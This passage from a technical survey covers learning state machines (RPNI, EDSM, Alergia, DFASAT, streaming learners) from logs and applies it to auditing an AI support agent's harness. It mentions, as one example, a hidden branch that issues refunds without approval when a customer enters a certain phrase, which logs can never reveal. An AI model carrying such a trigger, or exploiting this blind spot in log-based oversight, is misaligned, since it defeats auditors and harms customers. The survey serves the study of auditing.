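A machine with $n$ states has at most $n(n|\Sigma|+1)$ pairs to separate, each pair needs at most two strings, and no string has to be longer than about $2n$ symbols. The sample therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. Papazov and Flammarion trace such results to Gold's 1978 work on finite-state transducers (automata that also produce output) and to the publication of RPNI in 1992. De la Higuera showed in 1997 that context-free grammars have no such guarantee. Papazov and Flammarion prove that programs with unrestricted memory also lack this guarantee, even if the learner sees every external step of the computation.

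A log not designed for the learner may not contain a characteristic sample. It has no rejected strings, and an auditor who does not already know the error rule cannot supply the rejected strings e e d or e t e d. The log may also lack some of the accepted strings the sample needs, because the runs it records depend on what customers ask and how often tools fail. If failures are rare, a short log may contain no run in which the agent fails, recovers and finishes.

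The auditor also cannot check whether a log is good enough, because the characteristic sample depends on the machine the auditor is trying to find. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about RegORL, a method that learns an automaton from a fixed set of recorded runs and uses it to choose actions. Its guarantee holds only if the recordings separate the possible models. One cannot check this from the recordings alone, because the condition concerns models that the recordings fail to separate. One has to start from a list of candidate models and check them against each other.

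An alternative that does not depend on the target's structure is to label every string up to a certain length. Bordais and Neider recall that if two automata with at most $n$ states each accept different languages, they disagree on some string of at most $2n-2$ symbols. The support agent has five states, counting the dead state, so labels for all 87,381 strings of up to eight events would rule out every automaton with at most five states that accepts a different language.

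### What the hardness results imply

Even when a sample contains enough information to identify the machine, finding it can be computationally hard. Gold and Angluin both showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) describes a later proof by Zhang, which translates graph colouring into automata learning. Graph colouring is the problem of giving each vertex of a network a colour so that no two connected vertices match.

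Each vertex of the graph becomes a one-symbol string that the machine must reject. Each connection becomes another symbol, which the machine must accept after one of the vertices it connects and reject after the other. The states for two connected vertices therefore cannot merge, but those for unconnected vertices may. A machine with $K+1$ states, with the extra state as the start, can meet these requirements exactly when $K$ colours are enough to colour the graph. So choosing merges is a form of graph colouring, and an early merge that seems plausible can force extra colours later.

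Approximate answers are also hard to find. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a consistent machine with at most $m^c$ states, where $m$ is the number of states in the smallest consistent machine and $c$ is any constant. In 2014, Chalermsook and colleagues proved a stronger result, ruling out any guarantee substantially better than the unmerged prefix tree. Dumitru and colleagues show that finding the smallest machine remains NP-complete even when the sample consists of all prefixes of one binary string, which corresponds to watching a single run of a machine that shows a yes-or-no output after each step.

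These worst-case results show that no efficient method will find the smallest machine for every possible sample, but they do not show that samples from real agents are among the difficult ones. RPNI finds the smallest machine quickly when given a characteristic sample. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the sample is arbitrary, RPNI's result fits the data but may be larger than necessary. The smallest machine is also not always the true one, as the one-state result for logs without rejected strings shows.

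Bordais and Neider extended the hardness results to positive-only data. They studied the problem of finding a DFA with at most $n$ states that accepts all the recorded runs and as few other strings of up to $2n-2$ symbols as possible. They proved that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete, which was the first complexity result directly about learning DFAs from positive examples alone.

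Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that it is hard to predict which strings an unknown DFA accepts, even if the predictor can take any form, such as a neural network. An efficient algorithm that could do this even slightly better than chance, for every DFA and every distribution of strings, could also break cryptographic schemes such as RSA. The NP-hardness results apply only to finding a small automaton.

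Listing the permitted next symbols does not remove the barrier. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) gave the learner positive strings and, at every point in each string, a list of the symbols that could come next. An agent's log would have this form if the harness recorded which actions it would permit at each step. For the support agent, the list would reveal the rule immediately, since after two errors it would contain only h. But Bhattamishra and colleagues construct machines for which the lists are almost useless. They take a hard-to-learn DFA over strings of $N$ bits and add one more bit to each string. Both 0 and 1 are always permitted before the last position. At the last position, 1 is always permitted, but 0 is permitted only if the original DFA accepts the first $N$ bits. Predicting whether 0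 is permitted there is as hard as the original learning problem.

Proofs of this kind rely on specially chosen distributions of inputs, according to the review of the field in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025). The algorithm in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) instead uses random binary strings, each with a single accept-or-reject label. It learns to predict nearly all automata whose transitions are drawn at random, and the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of states. But in one version of the algorithm, the bound on the first batch of examples grows as the number of states to the power 573,722, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem shows that typical automata avoid the cryptographic barrier, without giving a usable method for logs. A harness is also not a random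 automaton, and an agent's runs are neither uniformly random nor labelled.

### How frequencies partly replace rejected strings

Gold's adversary withholds the run t d until the learner has committed to an answer. If runs are instead drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, common behaviour soon appears in the log, so the absence of a behaviour is evidence that it is rare. Suppose the support agent carried on after a second error 10% of the time. The probability that 50 recorded second errors would all lead to a handover is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Such a log is strong evidence against frequent violations, but not against very rare ones.

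This is why Alergia does not need rejected strings. According to Clark and Thollard's *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata* (2004), Carrasco and Oncina proved in 1999 that such an algorithm identifies the automaton's structure in the limit with probability one. De la Higuera and Thollard extended the result in 2000 to the transition probabilities, provided these are rational.

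For the guarantee to hold, the learner must detect ever smaller differences as the log grows, and it must also stop rejecting correct merges by chance. Alergia meets the first requirement because its threshold shrinks as visits accumulate. For the second, *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2026) bounds the probability of such an error in a single test by $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.05, these errors continue however large the log becomes, and a larger log brings more tests in which they can occur. The user therefore has to reduce $\alpha$ as the log grows, for example in proportion to a sufficiently high power of $1/N$ for $N$ runs. The threshold still shrinks, because $\alpha$ affects it only through the square root of the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

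Results about the limit do not show how much data is enough, so Clark and Thollard use a different standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned automaton's distribution over traces must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the learned one. The amount of data and computation must be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. Their state-merging algorithm meets this standard if the size of the problem includes two parameters besides the number of states and symbols.

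One is the distinguishability $\mu$ of the states. Two states are $\mu$-distinguishable if the probability of some continuation to the end of the run differs by at least $\mu$ between them. In the support agent, whose tool calls fail with probability 0.2, the continuation e h has probability 0.2 from *one error* and is impossible from *no error*. Every other continuation gives a smaller difference between these two states, and all other pairs of states are further apart, so $\mu = 0.2$ for the whole machine.

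With a limit of five errors, the best continuation is four failures and a handover, which has probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. Raising the limit by one error divides $\mu$ by five but adds only one state to the machine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* reports that researchers working on automaton-based decision methods replaced a similar parameter because it can shrink exponentially with the number of states.

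At $\delta = 0.05$, the part of Clark and Thollard's formula for telling states apart requires about 3,100 visits to a state when the limit is two errors, and about 67 million when it is five. The complete formula must also ensure accurate probabilities, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it requires more than $10^{23}$ fresh runs at each step for the simple two-error agent. In practice, Alergia can find that agent's error count in a typical log of about 100 runs. The theorem shows which quantities determine the difficulty, but its numbers are far too pessimistic for an operator to use when deciding how many runs to collect.

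The other parameter bounds the expected length of the rest of the run from any state. Clark and Thollard include it because an agent may rarely enter a state but then seldom leave it. For example, once in many thousands of runs, an agent might get stuck and repeat the same failing call hundreds of times. The log will probably contain no such run, but the learned automaton's error on one could be large enough to affect the average, because Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit. *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* shows that measuring error as the sum of absolute differences in probability permits a simpler algorithm and removes the dependence on length. Under that measure, a very improbable run can contribute only a very small error.

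Baumgartner and Verwer analyse a learner that reads its data as a stream and can undo merges when later runs contradict them. Their PAC analysis, like Clark and Thollard's, depends on distinguishability and on an upper bound on the number of states. It also assumes that runs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An agent's log violates this assumption if the operator updates the harness or replaces the model during recording.

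### The noisy-parity obstacle

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) gives strong reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could do without distinguishability. It shows that an efficient learner for all probabilistic automata would also solve learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

Suppose each trace begins with 40 random events, each 0 or 1. The machine tracks whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of the 40 positions is even or odd, and its final event usually gives the answer but is sometimes wrong. About 80 states suffice, two for each position. If the first position is in the subset, the two states that follow it differ only in the last event, after 39 more random ones. Each continuation has a probability of at most $2^{-39}$, so $\mu$ is less than two in a trillion. A learner that compares frequencies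 would merge the two states and find only random events.

The obstacle depends on the noise. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* notes that parity is easy to learn from error-free data, because each trace gives an equation about the secret subset and ordinary algebra can solve these equations. It also notes that no efficient learner can find parity from statistical queries, which return only estimated averages over the data. Frequency comparisons such as Alergia's use averages of this kind.

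Kearns and colleagues' result applies to learners whose output can calculate the probability of a given trace, as any probabilistic automaton can. For learners that only have to generate similar traces, Kearns and colleagues could prove hardness only for a much more powerful class of distributions. Nothing suggests that agents commonly compute secret parities, but the result shows that a small machine can have memory that affects every run and still be practically impossible to find, even when the log contains enough information to determine it.

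### What stays invisible with unlimited data

If data and computation are unlimited and the learner makes no errors, the Myhill-Nerode equivalence determines what it recovers. A continuation distinguishes two histories if adding it gives a possible complete run for only one of them, and two histories are equivalent if no continuation distinguishes them. For the support agent, t and t t are equivalent because they allow the same continuations. The continuation e h distinguishes t from e because it is possible only after e.

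Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state. Fernando and colleagues cite Rabin and Scott's proof that the resulting automaton is the smallest for its language. The states are therefore defined by the set of possible traces, and the program that produced the traces may be organised differently. The support agent's harness might have separate code for refunds and deliveries, each with its own error counter. If the events follow the same rule in both cases, the learned machine has a single counter. The harness might also count successful calls without ever using the count, and no trace would show this.

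For probabilistic automata, two histories are equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. Here too, a learner can at best recover the groups of equivalent histories. Cheng's algorithm, for example, reconstructs the states that a long run keeps visiting, but it cannot distinguish states with identical continuation probabilities, and the state names are arbitrary.

Unlimited data from one source also contain no information about situations that never arise there. For example, a harness may contain a branch that issues refunds without approval when a customer enters a certain phrase. If no customer ever enters it, the traces have the same distribution as those from a harness without the branch, however many are logged.

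The division between agent and environment is partly visible. Suppose the log marks which events are the agent's actions $a_i$ and which are the environment's responses $o_i$, and let $h_i$ be the history before step $i$. The probability of a trace is then

$$P(\text{trace}) = \prod_i A(a_i \mid h_i)\,E(o_i \mid h_i, a_i),$$

where $A$ describes the agent's behaviour and $E$ the environment's. Unlimited data determine both factors for every history that occurs. They do not determine what the agent would do after a history that this environment never produces, or how $A$ divides into the harness's program and the model's choices.

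The location of the memory can be equally uncertain. Suppose the order system's second error message reads "attempt 2 of 2", and the abstraction function turns every error message into the symbol e. The agent can then follow the rule by reading only the latest message, because the order system counts the errors. The learned machine still needs a separate state for two errors, because the symbol e omits the number. Papazov and Flammarion state more generally that an observer can infer internal computation from external behaviour only by knowing the system's architecture in advance.

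## How accurate are the learners when the true machine is known?

Researchers can measure a learner's accuracy directly by building a machine, generating strings from it, and comparing the learner's answers with the machine's. Three public competitions did this between 1997 and 2012. Their scores are dated, but they show when state merging works and how it fails. This is hard to see from an agent's log because the true machine is unknown.

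### Random machines and a sudden drop

*Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes the first competition, for which the organisers posted sixteen problems online. Each target was a random DFA over two symbols with roughly 64, 128, 256 or 512 states, and a coin toss decided whether each state accepted. The training strings, each labelled as accepted or rejected, were a random sample of all binary strings up to a certain length. The four training sets for 64-state targets held between 1,521 and 4,456 of the 65,535 possible strings, and those for 512-state targets held between 32,500 and 115,000 of about 4.2 million.

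Contestants then had to label 1,800 new strings. The only feedback they got from the server was whether at least 99% of their labels were right, so they could not tune their programs by repeated submission. The four problems with the most data were for practice, and an older merging program could already solve them. Contestants solved nine of the other twelve. Hugues Juillé solved the first four with a beam search, which follows many sequences of merges in parallel, but it needed too much computation for the larger targets. The larger problems at the two middle densities were then solved with EDSM, which gives priority to merges with many agreeing labels. Juillé also solved the 64-state problem with the sparsest data, by adding a search over EDSM's first decisions. The three larger problems at that density were still unsolved in 1998.

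Lang and colleagues later ran EDSM on 100 new problems of each kind. For 64-state targets, the median error was 0.4% with 2,499 training strings and about 48% with 1,521. For 512-state targets, it was 0.04% with 60,000 strings and 50% with 32,500. Guessing also gives an error of 50%, so with less than half of the training strings removed, EDSM did about as well as chance.

A calculation by Rodney Price, who invented EDSM, helps explain the drop. Building a 64-state machine over two symbols takes at most 65 merges. Suppose each comparison of two labels has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong merge. If we take $2^{-t}$ as the chance that a merge is wrong after passing $t$ comparisons, all 65 merges are right with probability $(1-2^{-t})^{65}$. This is 94% for $t=10$ but only 13% for $t=5$. In the competition's 64-state problems, the best first merge passed 13 comparisons with 2,499 strings and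 5 with 1,521.

### How one wrong merge spreads

Errors also compound, because each merge constrains the later ones. Suppose RPNI receives the support agent's four runs, t d, t e d, e t d and e e h, and only four rejected strings. Three of the rejected strings are the unfinished runs t, e and e e. The fourth is t h, in which the agent hands over after a successful call.

The learner first tries to merge the state after e with the start. This merge is wrong, but the learner accepts it because e h is not on the rejected list. Folding also merges in the state after e e, so the start now permits a handover. The next candidate is the state after t, which is equivalent to the start. But merging them would now make the machine accept t h, so RPNI rejects the correct merge and promotes the state to red. The agent counts errors, but the learned machine tracks successful calls instead.

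In a larger problem, the learner compares every later candidate with these faulty red states, so Lang and colleagues describe right and wrong decisions as snowballing. The order of the first steps therefore matters a great deal. The best policy they describe first promotes every blue state that cannot be merged with any red state, and only then makes the highest-scoring merge. Waiting gives the learner more candidates, one of which is likely to have strong support. When they reversed these two steps on 100 problems with 2,500 strings each, the median error rose from 0.4% to 39%.

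They also compared two versions of EDSM on 1,000 problems with 64-state targets and 2,000 strings. The red-blue version reached 99% accuracy on 311 problems, and a slower version that can merge any two states did so on 379. Running both and keeping the smaller machine raised that count to 423, because the two often failed on different problems. An operator can also run a learner in several merge orders and treat disagreement as a warning. Keeping the smaller machine is riskier with an unlabelled log, where a machine can be small because the learner merged too much.

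Later research also focused on these decisions. In *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges*, Guillaumier and Abela (2021) studied thousands of random problems to find out when merging succeeds, then built an evolutionary algorithm that searches over short sequences of merges.

### Machines that resemble software

Abbadingo's targets were unlike most software. They had only two symbols, and any two states were equally likely to be connected. The organisers of StaMinA, a competition that opened in 2010, looked at 20 existing software models and found a different pattern, which Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues describe in *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*. Most states had one or two transitions in and out, while one or two states acted as hubs, like the main menu of a program. The organisers generated 100 targets with this structure, each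 with about 50 states and between 2 and 50 symbols.

Such a machine rejects almost every random string, so random strings would have given the learners little information. The organisers instead took random walks through each target to produce accepted strings, and made about three random edits to accepted strings to produce rejected ones. The full training sample had about 9,000 strings, and the smaller samples had a half, a quarter or an eighth of that. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of accepted strings that the learned machine accepts and the share of rejected strings that it rejects, so a machine that accepts everything scores zero.

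These were the average scores of the baseline, a red-blue version of EDSM:

| Symbols | Full sample | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Random guessing scores about 0.5. With ten or more symbols, halving the sample lowered the baseline's score most of the way to that level. One reason is that two different states of a large-alphabet machine may share no outgoing symbols, so the learner compares few labels when merging them and a wrong merge causes no clash.

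Agent logs tend to fall in the worst part of this table. The datasets of Cho and colleagues have 6 to 42 symbols, and all but the large SWE-agent log have at most 500 traces, fewer than the roughly 1,125 strings in StaMinA's sparsest samples. An agent's harness may have far fewer than 50 states, which would make the task easier, but its log has no labels, which makes the task harder.

### Replacing greedy choices with a solver

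The winning program, DFASAT, did much better than the baseline, EDSM. Heule and Verwer report in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* that on the hardest problems, with 50 symbols and an eighth of the sample, DFASAT reached 95% accuracy and EDSM reached 52%. DFASAT also passed the 99% threshold on all five problems with 50 symbols and half of the sample.

DFASAT treats the choice of merges as a graph-colouring problem, in which each of $k$ colours stands for a state of the final machine. A tree state where an accepted string ends may not share a colour with one where a rejected string ends. If two states share a colour, their successors on the same symbol must share one too. DFASAT looks for a colouring with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. If no colouring exists, DFASAT tries again with $k+1$ colours.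 The solver can revise any earlier choice that turns out to be wrong.

The number of conditions in the puzzle grows with the number of tree states times $k^2$, and a direct translation of the StaMinA problems would have needed hundreds of millions. DFASAT therefore begins with ordinary greedy merging and calls the solver once there are fewer than 1,000 unsettled tree states that accepted strings reach. Greedy merging suits the early stage because the first merges draw on many examples. Each new red state divides the data further, so the greedy score becomes unreliable just when the puzzle is small enough to solve exactly.

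The solver accounted for only part of the improvement. Heule and Verwer also replaced EDSM's score with one that rewards overlap between two states' accepted behaviour. They call their ban on adding transitions to red states "extremely important" for the StaMinA problems. Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012) report in *STAMINA* that other entries also improved on the earlier state of the art.

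DFASAT also chose its answers by vote. On some problems it found hundreds of small machines that fitted the training strings, but none reached 99% alone. Heule and Verwer randomised the greedy phase, collected many such machines, and accepted a test string if at least 10% of them accepted it. The vote predicts well, but it gives an auditor many different diagrams and no reason to prefer one.

Exact search has its clearest advantage on small problems. For a target with about 20 states and two symbols, it often finds the smallest consistent machine within minutes. But that machine may still be wrong if the data are sparse. *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data* examined smallest machines learned from StaMinA-style samples and found that they still did poorly on test strings as the alphabet grew. Exact search alone doesn't help with a log that has no rejected strings,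 because it returns the one-state machine.

### Probabilistic targets

The 2012 PAutomaC competition (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013) is closer to learning from an agent's log, because learners received strings without labels and had to estimate probabilities. A third of its 48 artificial targets were deterministic probabilistic automata, the type that state merging produces. The others were hidden Markov models and non-deterministic automata, in which the same events can lead to several states.

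Contestants assigned a probability to each string in a test set, and the organisers compared these with the true probabilities using perplexity:

$$2^{-\sum_x P_T(x)\log_2 P_C(x)}.$$

Here $P_T(x)$ is the true probability of the string $x$ and $P_C(x)$ is the contestant's estimate, both scaled to sum to one over the test set. The true probabilities give the lowest possible perplexity. *PAutomaC* notes that this scoring also checks whether improbable strings receive suitably low probabilities.

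The winners, Shibata and Yoshinaka, used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws guesses about the hidden states behind the strings, without merging states. Ten years after the competition, Verwer and Hammerschmidt ran FlexFringe on the same problems. The table, calculated from their figures, gives each method's worst result as a percentage above the lowest possible perplexity.

| Method | Worst of 16 deterministic targets | Worst of 32 other targets |
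|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling (2012 winner) | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Best merging entry of 2012 (team Llorens) | 2% | 6% |
| Alergia as published in 1994 | 141% | 173% |
| Alergia with FlexFringe's changes | 3% | 30% |
| Merging by the AIC rule | 0.4% | 13% |

The original Alergia did badly even on targets of the type it is designed to learn, and Verwer and Hammerschmidt blame merges of states with too few visits. Their improved version merges frequent states first, does not consider rare states for merging, and pools rare symbols before testing them. The AIC rule, which weighs the predictive accuracy a merge loses against the number of transitions it removes, came close to the optimum on every deterministic target. On the other targets, its median excess over the optimum was only about 0.8%, but it failed badly on a few where Gibbs sampling did not.

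A learner can get a good perplexity score and still miss a rule. Suppose the support agent's tools fail with probability 0.002 and it finishes with probability 0.2, as before. A learner that merges all three working states loses the error count, and its machine lets the agent hand over at any time. Fewer than one run in 10,000 reaches a second error, so the machine's perplexity over all possible runs is only about 0.1% above the minimum, which would be an excellent result by the standards of the table.

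### A broader test from 2023

*Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* (Soubki and Heinz, 2023) tested RPNI, EDSM and Alergia on 1,140 languages from MLRegTest, a collection designed to cover many kinds of regular language. The alphabets had 4 or 16 symbols, and the training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings, half accepted and half rejected. To use Alergia on labelled data, Soubki and Heinz trained one automaton on the accepted strings and another on the rejected ones, then classified each test string according to which automaton gave it the higher probability.

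EDSM was the most accurate of the three overall, but even with 100,000 training strings, each averaged only between 65% and 66%. Neural networks that other researchers had trained on the same data reached between 75% and 86%. On pairs of test strings that differed by a single edit, the merging algorithms averaged only about 54%. Such pairs matter to an auditor because one extra failed call can separate a permitted run from a forbidden one.

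The learned machine had the same number of states as the true machine in only 2.5% of the experiments. It was larger in about three quarters of them and smaller in about a quarter. Half of EDSM's machines had more than 6.6 times as many states as the true machine. Even the right number of states was weak evidence of a correct result. Among machines of the right size, average accuracy was 56% for Alergia, 89% for EDSM and 94% for RPNI.

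Much of the error came from the choice of training strings, all of which had at least 20 symbols. Soubki and Heinz added fewer than 1,000 shorter strings to each training set, and EDSM's accuracy rose from 61% to 76% on the smallest set and from 66% to 81% on the largest. EDSM was therefore more accurate with fewer than 2,000 strings, some of them short, than with 100,000 long ones. This fits the theory of characteristic samples, which need short strings to tell states apart. Alergia gained only about two points on the smaller sets and lost two on the largest. Soubki and Heinz did not retrain the neural networks with the short strings, so the experiment does not show which approach is better when the data are well chosen.

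### How closely do these tests resemble an agent's log?

The most obvious difference is that an agent's log has no rejected strings. StaMinA's organisers made theirs by editing accepted strings and discarding any that the true machine still accepted, a check that an auditor can't make without knowing the machine. The results for EDSM and DFASAT therefore show what merging can do with labels that an agent's log doesn't provide, and PAutomaC's results are more relevant.

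Random targets are also easier in one respect. When a coin toss decides whether each state accepts, two different states have a 50% chance of differing in their own labels, before any continuation is considered. The support agent's *no error* and *one error* states differ only after a further error. If each comparison had a 5% chance of exposing a wrong merge instead of 50%, the learner would need about 135 comparisons per merge instead of ten for the same 94% confidence, by Price's formula. However, a harness written by people is probably more regular than a random graph, and a learner designed to use that regularity could benefit from it.

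The competition data were also free of errors, and each sample came from one unchanging machine. Two competitions in 2004 added noise to the training data, as Walkinshaw and colleagues mention, but StaMinA did not. In an agent's log, one dropped message can turn e e h into e h, which looks like a breach of the error rule. Algorithms such as RPNI and EDSM cannot tolerate such errors, because one false label is enough to block a correct merge. Alergia can tolerate a few false events in a frequently visited state, but in a rarely visited one they may be most of the evidence.

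Finally, a real log doesn't come with the true machine, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues note that learners of unlabelled data often have no ground truth to aim at. When Verwer and Hammerschmidt learned a machine from 4,855 traces of the distributed file system HDFS, they noticed that only two traces took a path that bypassed the states nearly all the others passed through. Reasoning from the diagram, they thought the learner had probably made a mistake. Rereading the two traces would confirm which events occurred, but not whether the system had been in a different state.

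## What happens when the log is very large?

With a large log, the learner may run out of memory or time before it finishes, which better engineering can fix. Or it may finish but return many more states than it did for a small log, because it has enough data to detect differences that have little to do with how the agent works.

### Where the time and memory go

The prefix tree gains a state whenever a run's sequence of events so far doesn't match the start of any earlier run. If runs are long and varied, nearly every event adds a state. In *Log-Based Behavioral System Model Inference Using Reinforcement Learning*, Symeonidis, Olsthoorn and Panichella studied logs from the XRP Ledger, a distributed payment system. Their tree for 160 traces had 160,322 states, or about 1,000 per trace. A machine with one state per type of log message needed only 87 states for the same traces.

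A learner that could merge any two states of that tree would have about 13 billion pairs to choose from. The red-blue procedure considers far fewer. With 20 red states and 40 symbols, there are at most about 800 blue states, so the learner has at most about 16,000 pairs to try at each step. If it considers only the most frequent blue state, it has 20 pairs to try. Verwer and Hammerschmidt recommend this setting for speed as well as accuracy.

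Each trial merge also requires folding, which can join hundreds more pairs of states. In FlexFringe, updating the counts for these pairs is usually the slowest part of a merge.

Suppose the tree has $N$ states and the final machine has $n$. A learner that handles one blue state at a time examines at most $n|\Sigma|$ blue states. It tries each one against at most $n$ red states, and folding visits at most $N$ tree states per trial, so the total work is at most proportional to $n^2|\Sigma|N$. If $n$ stays fixed while the log grows, the run time grows at most in proportion to the tree's size. But if the test rejects nearly every merge, $n$ approaches $N$, and the work can approach the cube of the tree's size.

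Measured run times vary just as widely. FlexFringe learned a machine from the 4,855 file-system traces of HDFS in less than a second, and processed all 48 PAutomaC training sets in 20 minutes on one processor thread. Cho and colleagues gave a version of RPNI that did not collapse to one state 120 seconds per dataset, and it ran out of time on seven of eight agent datasets. One of its unfinished machines still had 63,897 states. The software may partly explain this, since they used AALpy, a Python library, and Python is slow for this kind of work. Their own directly-follows construction took between 1 and 110 milliseconds because it involves no trial merges.

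Some systems need a large $n$ no matter how well the learner works. In the HDFS log, three kinds of event each occur three times, and they can largely run in parallel. If their order were completely free, a deterministic machine would need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states to track how many of each had occurred. Verwer and Hammerschmidt point out that Petri nets, the diagrams used in process mining, can represent a parallel event with a single transition, but they find that process-mining methods have much more trouble with counting and with context from earlier events.

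### Fetching only the traces the learner needs

Operators often keep logs in a database already. *Database-assisted automata learning* (Walinga, Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) describes DAALder, a learner that leaves the log there and builds a small prefix tree from a few traces. If the best merge for a blue state scores less than twice as much as the next best, DAALder treats the decision as uncertain and queries the database for up to $k$ more traces that begin with the string leading to that state. Once it has a complete machine, it checks the machine against randomly chosen traces from the database and makes further queries if the machine gets any of them wrong.

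Walinga and colleagues compared DAALder with EDSM on random machines with 200 states and two symbols. The logs ranged from 625 labelled traces to 40.96 million. On the largest logs, EDSM failed after trying to allocate more than 100 GB of memory, while DAALder needed only a few gigabytes. Both learners did no better than guessing with 40,000 traces or fewer, but were perfectly accurate with 80,000 or more. DAALder was slowest near 40,000 traces, where it kept fetching traces in search of evidence that the log did not contain. Walinga and colleagues stopped some of these runs after more than ten hours.

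The sudden rise in accuracy makes the memory saving less impressive. If 80,000 traces are enough, an operator with 40.96 million could give EDSM a random 0.2% of them and get the same machine. Walinga and colleagues acknowledge that their evenly sampled data favour this approach. They expect DAALder to do better than random sampling when only rare traces reveal certain transitions, as in a log where few runs reach a second error, but they did not test this. The traces they gave DAALder were also labelled, unlike those in an agent's log.

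### Keeping counts instead of the tree

A streaming learner reads each trace once and then discards it. *Adaptively learning probabilistic deterministic automata from data streams* (Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, 2013) presents one with proven guarantees. The learner keeps settled states and candidate states, much like red and blue states. Each state has a sketch, a small summary of the continuations seen after it. When a candidate has received enough traces, the learner compares its sketch with those of the settled states. The test can return "equal", "distinct" or "unknown". If it returns "unknown", the learner tries again once the candidate has twice as many traces.

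The sketch has a fixed number of counters, $K$, each assigned to one continuation. If a new continuation arrives when all the counters are in use, it takes over the counter with the lowest value, which then increases by one. A count can therefore be too high, by at most $1/K$ of the number of continuations seen. In the simplest version, $K = 8/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distinguishability of the machine's states. Each state of the support agent therefore needs 40 counters when the limit is two errors ($\mu = 0.2$), and 5,000 when it is five ($\mu = 0.0016$).

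Memory use therefore grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, whereas earlier algorithms with similar guarantees needed $1/\mu^2$. The number of traces required still grows with $1/\mu^2$, so sketches do not make similar states easier to distinguish. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, prove that every algorithm built like the existing ones must depend on $\mu$. They did not test the streaming learner on data, and they think a strict implementation would probably be impractical.

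*Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2022) presents a practical streaming learner built in FlexFringe. It uses count-min sketches, which are tables of counters in which each row has its own rule for assigning continuations to cells. To record a continuation, the learner adds one to its cell in every row. To look up the count, it takes the lowest value among those cells, because other continuations that share a cell can only raise its value. The learner keeps the red states, the blue states and one further layer of the tree, and uses the sketches for everything beyond that.

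On the PAutomaC problems, this learner took less than 40 seconds in total, compared with 258 seconds for a version of Alergia that loaded all the data. On one problem, memory use fell from 2 GB to 57 MB. But its perplexity averaged 2.29 above the true machine's, compared with 0.63 for Alergia. The operator must also choose the size of the sketches in advance, and with a large alphabet, so many items can share cells that the counts become unreliable.

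Part of the accuracy loss comes from merging too early. An ordinary streaming learner that makes a wrong merge after 500 traces cannot correct it after 50,000. To address this, Baumgartner and Verwer changed the learner in their 2026 paper so that it saves the current machine and undoes every merge after each batch of traces. It then reads the next batch and retries the old merges in order, dropping any that now fail the test. This greatly improved streaming with Alergia's ordinary counts, and the best version was nearly as accurate as learning from all the data at once. On the problem that used the most memory, it needed 123 MB instead of 3.1 GB.

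Baumgartner and Verwer also tried Balle and colleagues' test, which did badly when comparing two states if one had many more visits than the other. For states with about 8,000 and 11,000 visits, the main term in the test's margin of error was 0.2. For states with about 25,000 and 950 visits, it was 0.45, which was too large for the test to classify two very similar states as equal. Replacing it with Alergia's test solved most of the problem.

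### Dividing the log or learning how to merge

Another way to save time is to split the log and learn the parts separately. Symeonidis and colleagues describe a version of k-tails that groups parts of traces by event type, so that many computers can work on them at once. The operator must encode the data specially for each application. They also describe SCALER, which learns one machine for each component of a system and then combines the machines using the dependencies between components that appear in the traces.

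This approach could suit an agent whose tools and subagents keep separate logs, but a rule may depend on events in more than one log. Suppose a support agent's second failed call causes a handover, and the order system logs the failed calls while the helpdesk logs the handovers. Neither log shows the connection, so the learner can find the rule only when it combines the two machines.

Symeonidis and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their program moved through a machine and decided at each state whether to merge it with some of its successors, based on how many transitions left the state and how evenly the traces were spread among them. It was rewarded for making the machine smaller without losing too much accuracy. The program did not settle on a consistent policy. The best machine from the main experiment had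 44 states instead of 102, but it accepted 16% of the incorrect test traces. Symeonidis and colleagues attribute such results to almost random merging. Their measurements of run time were inconclusive.

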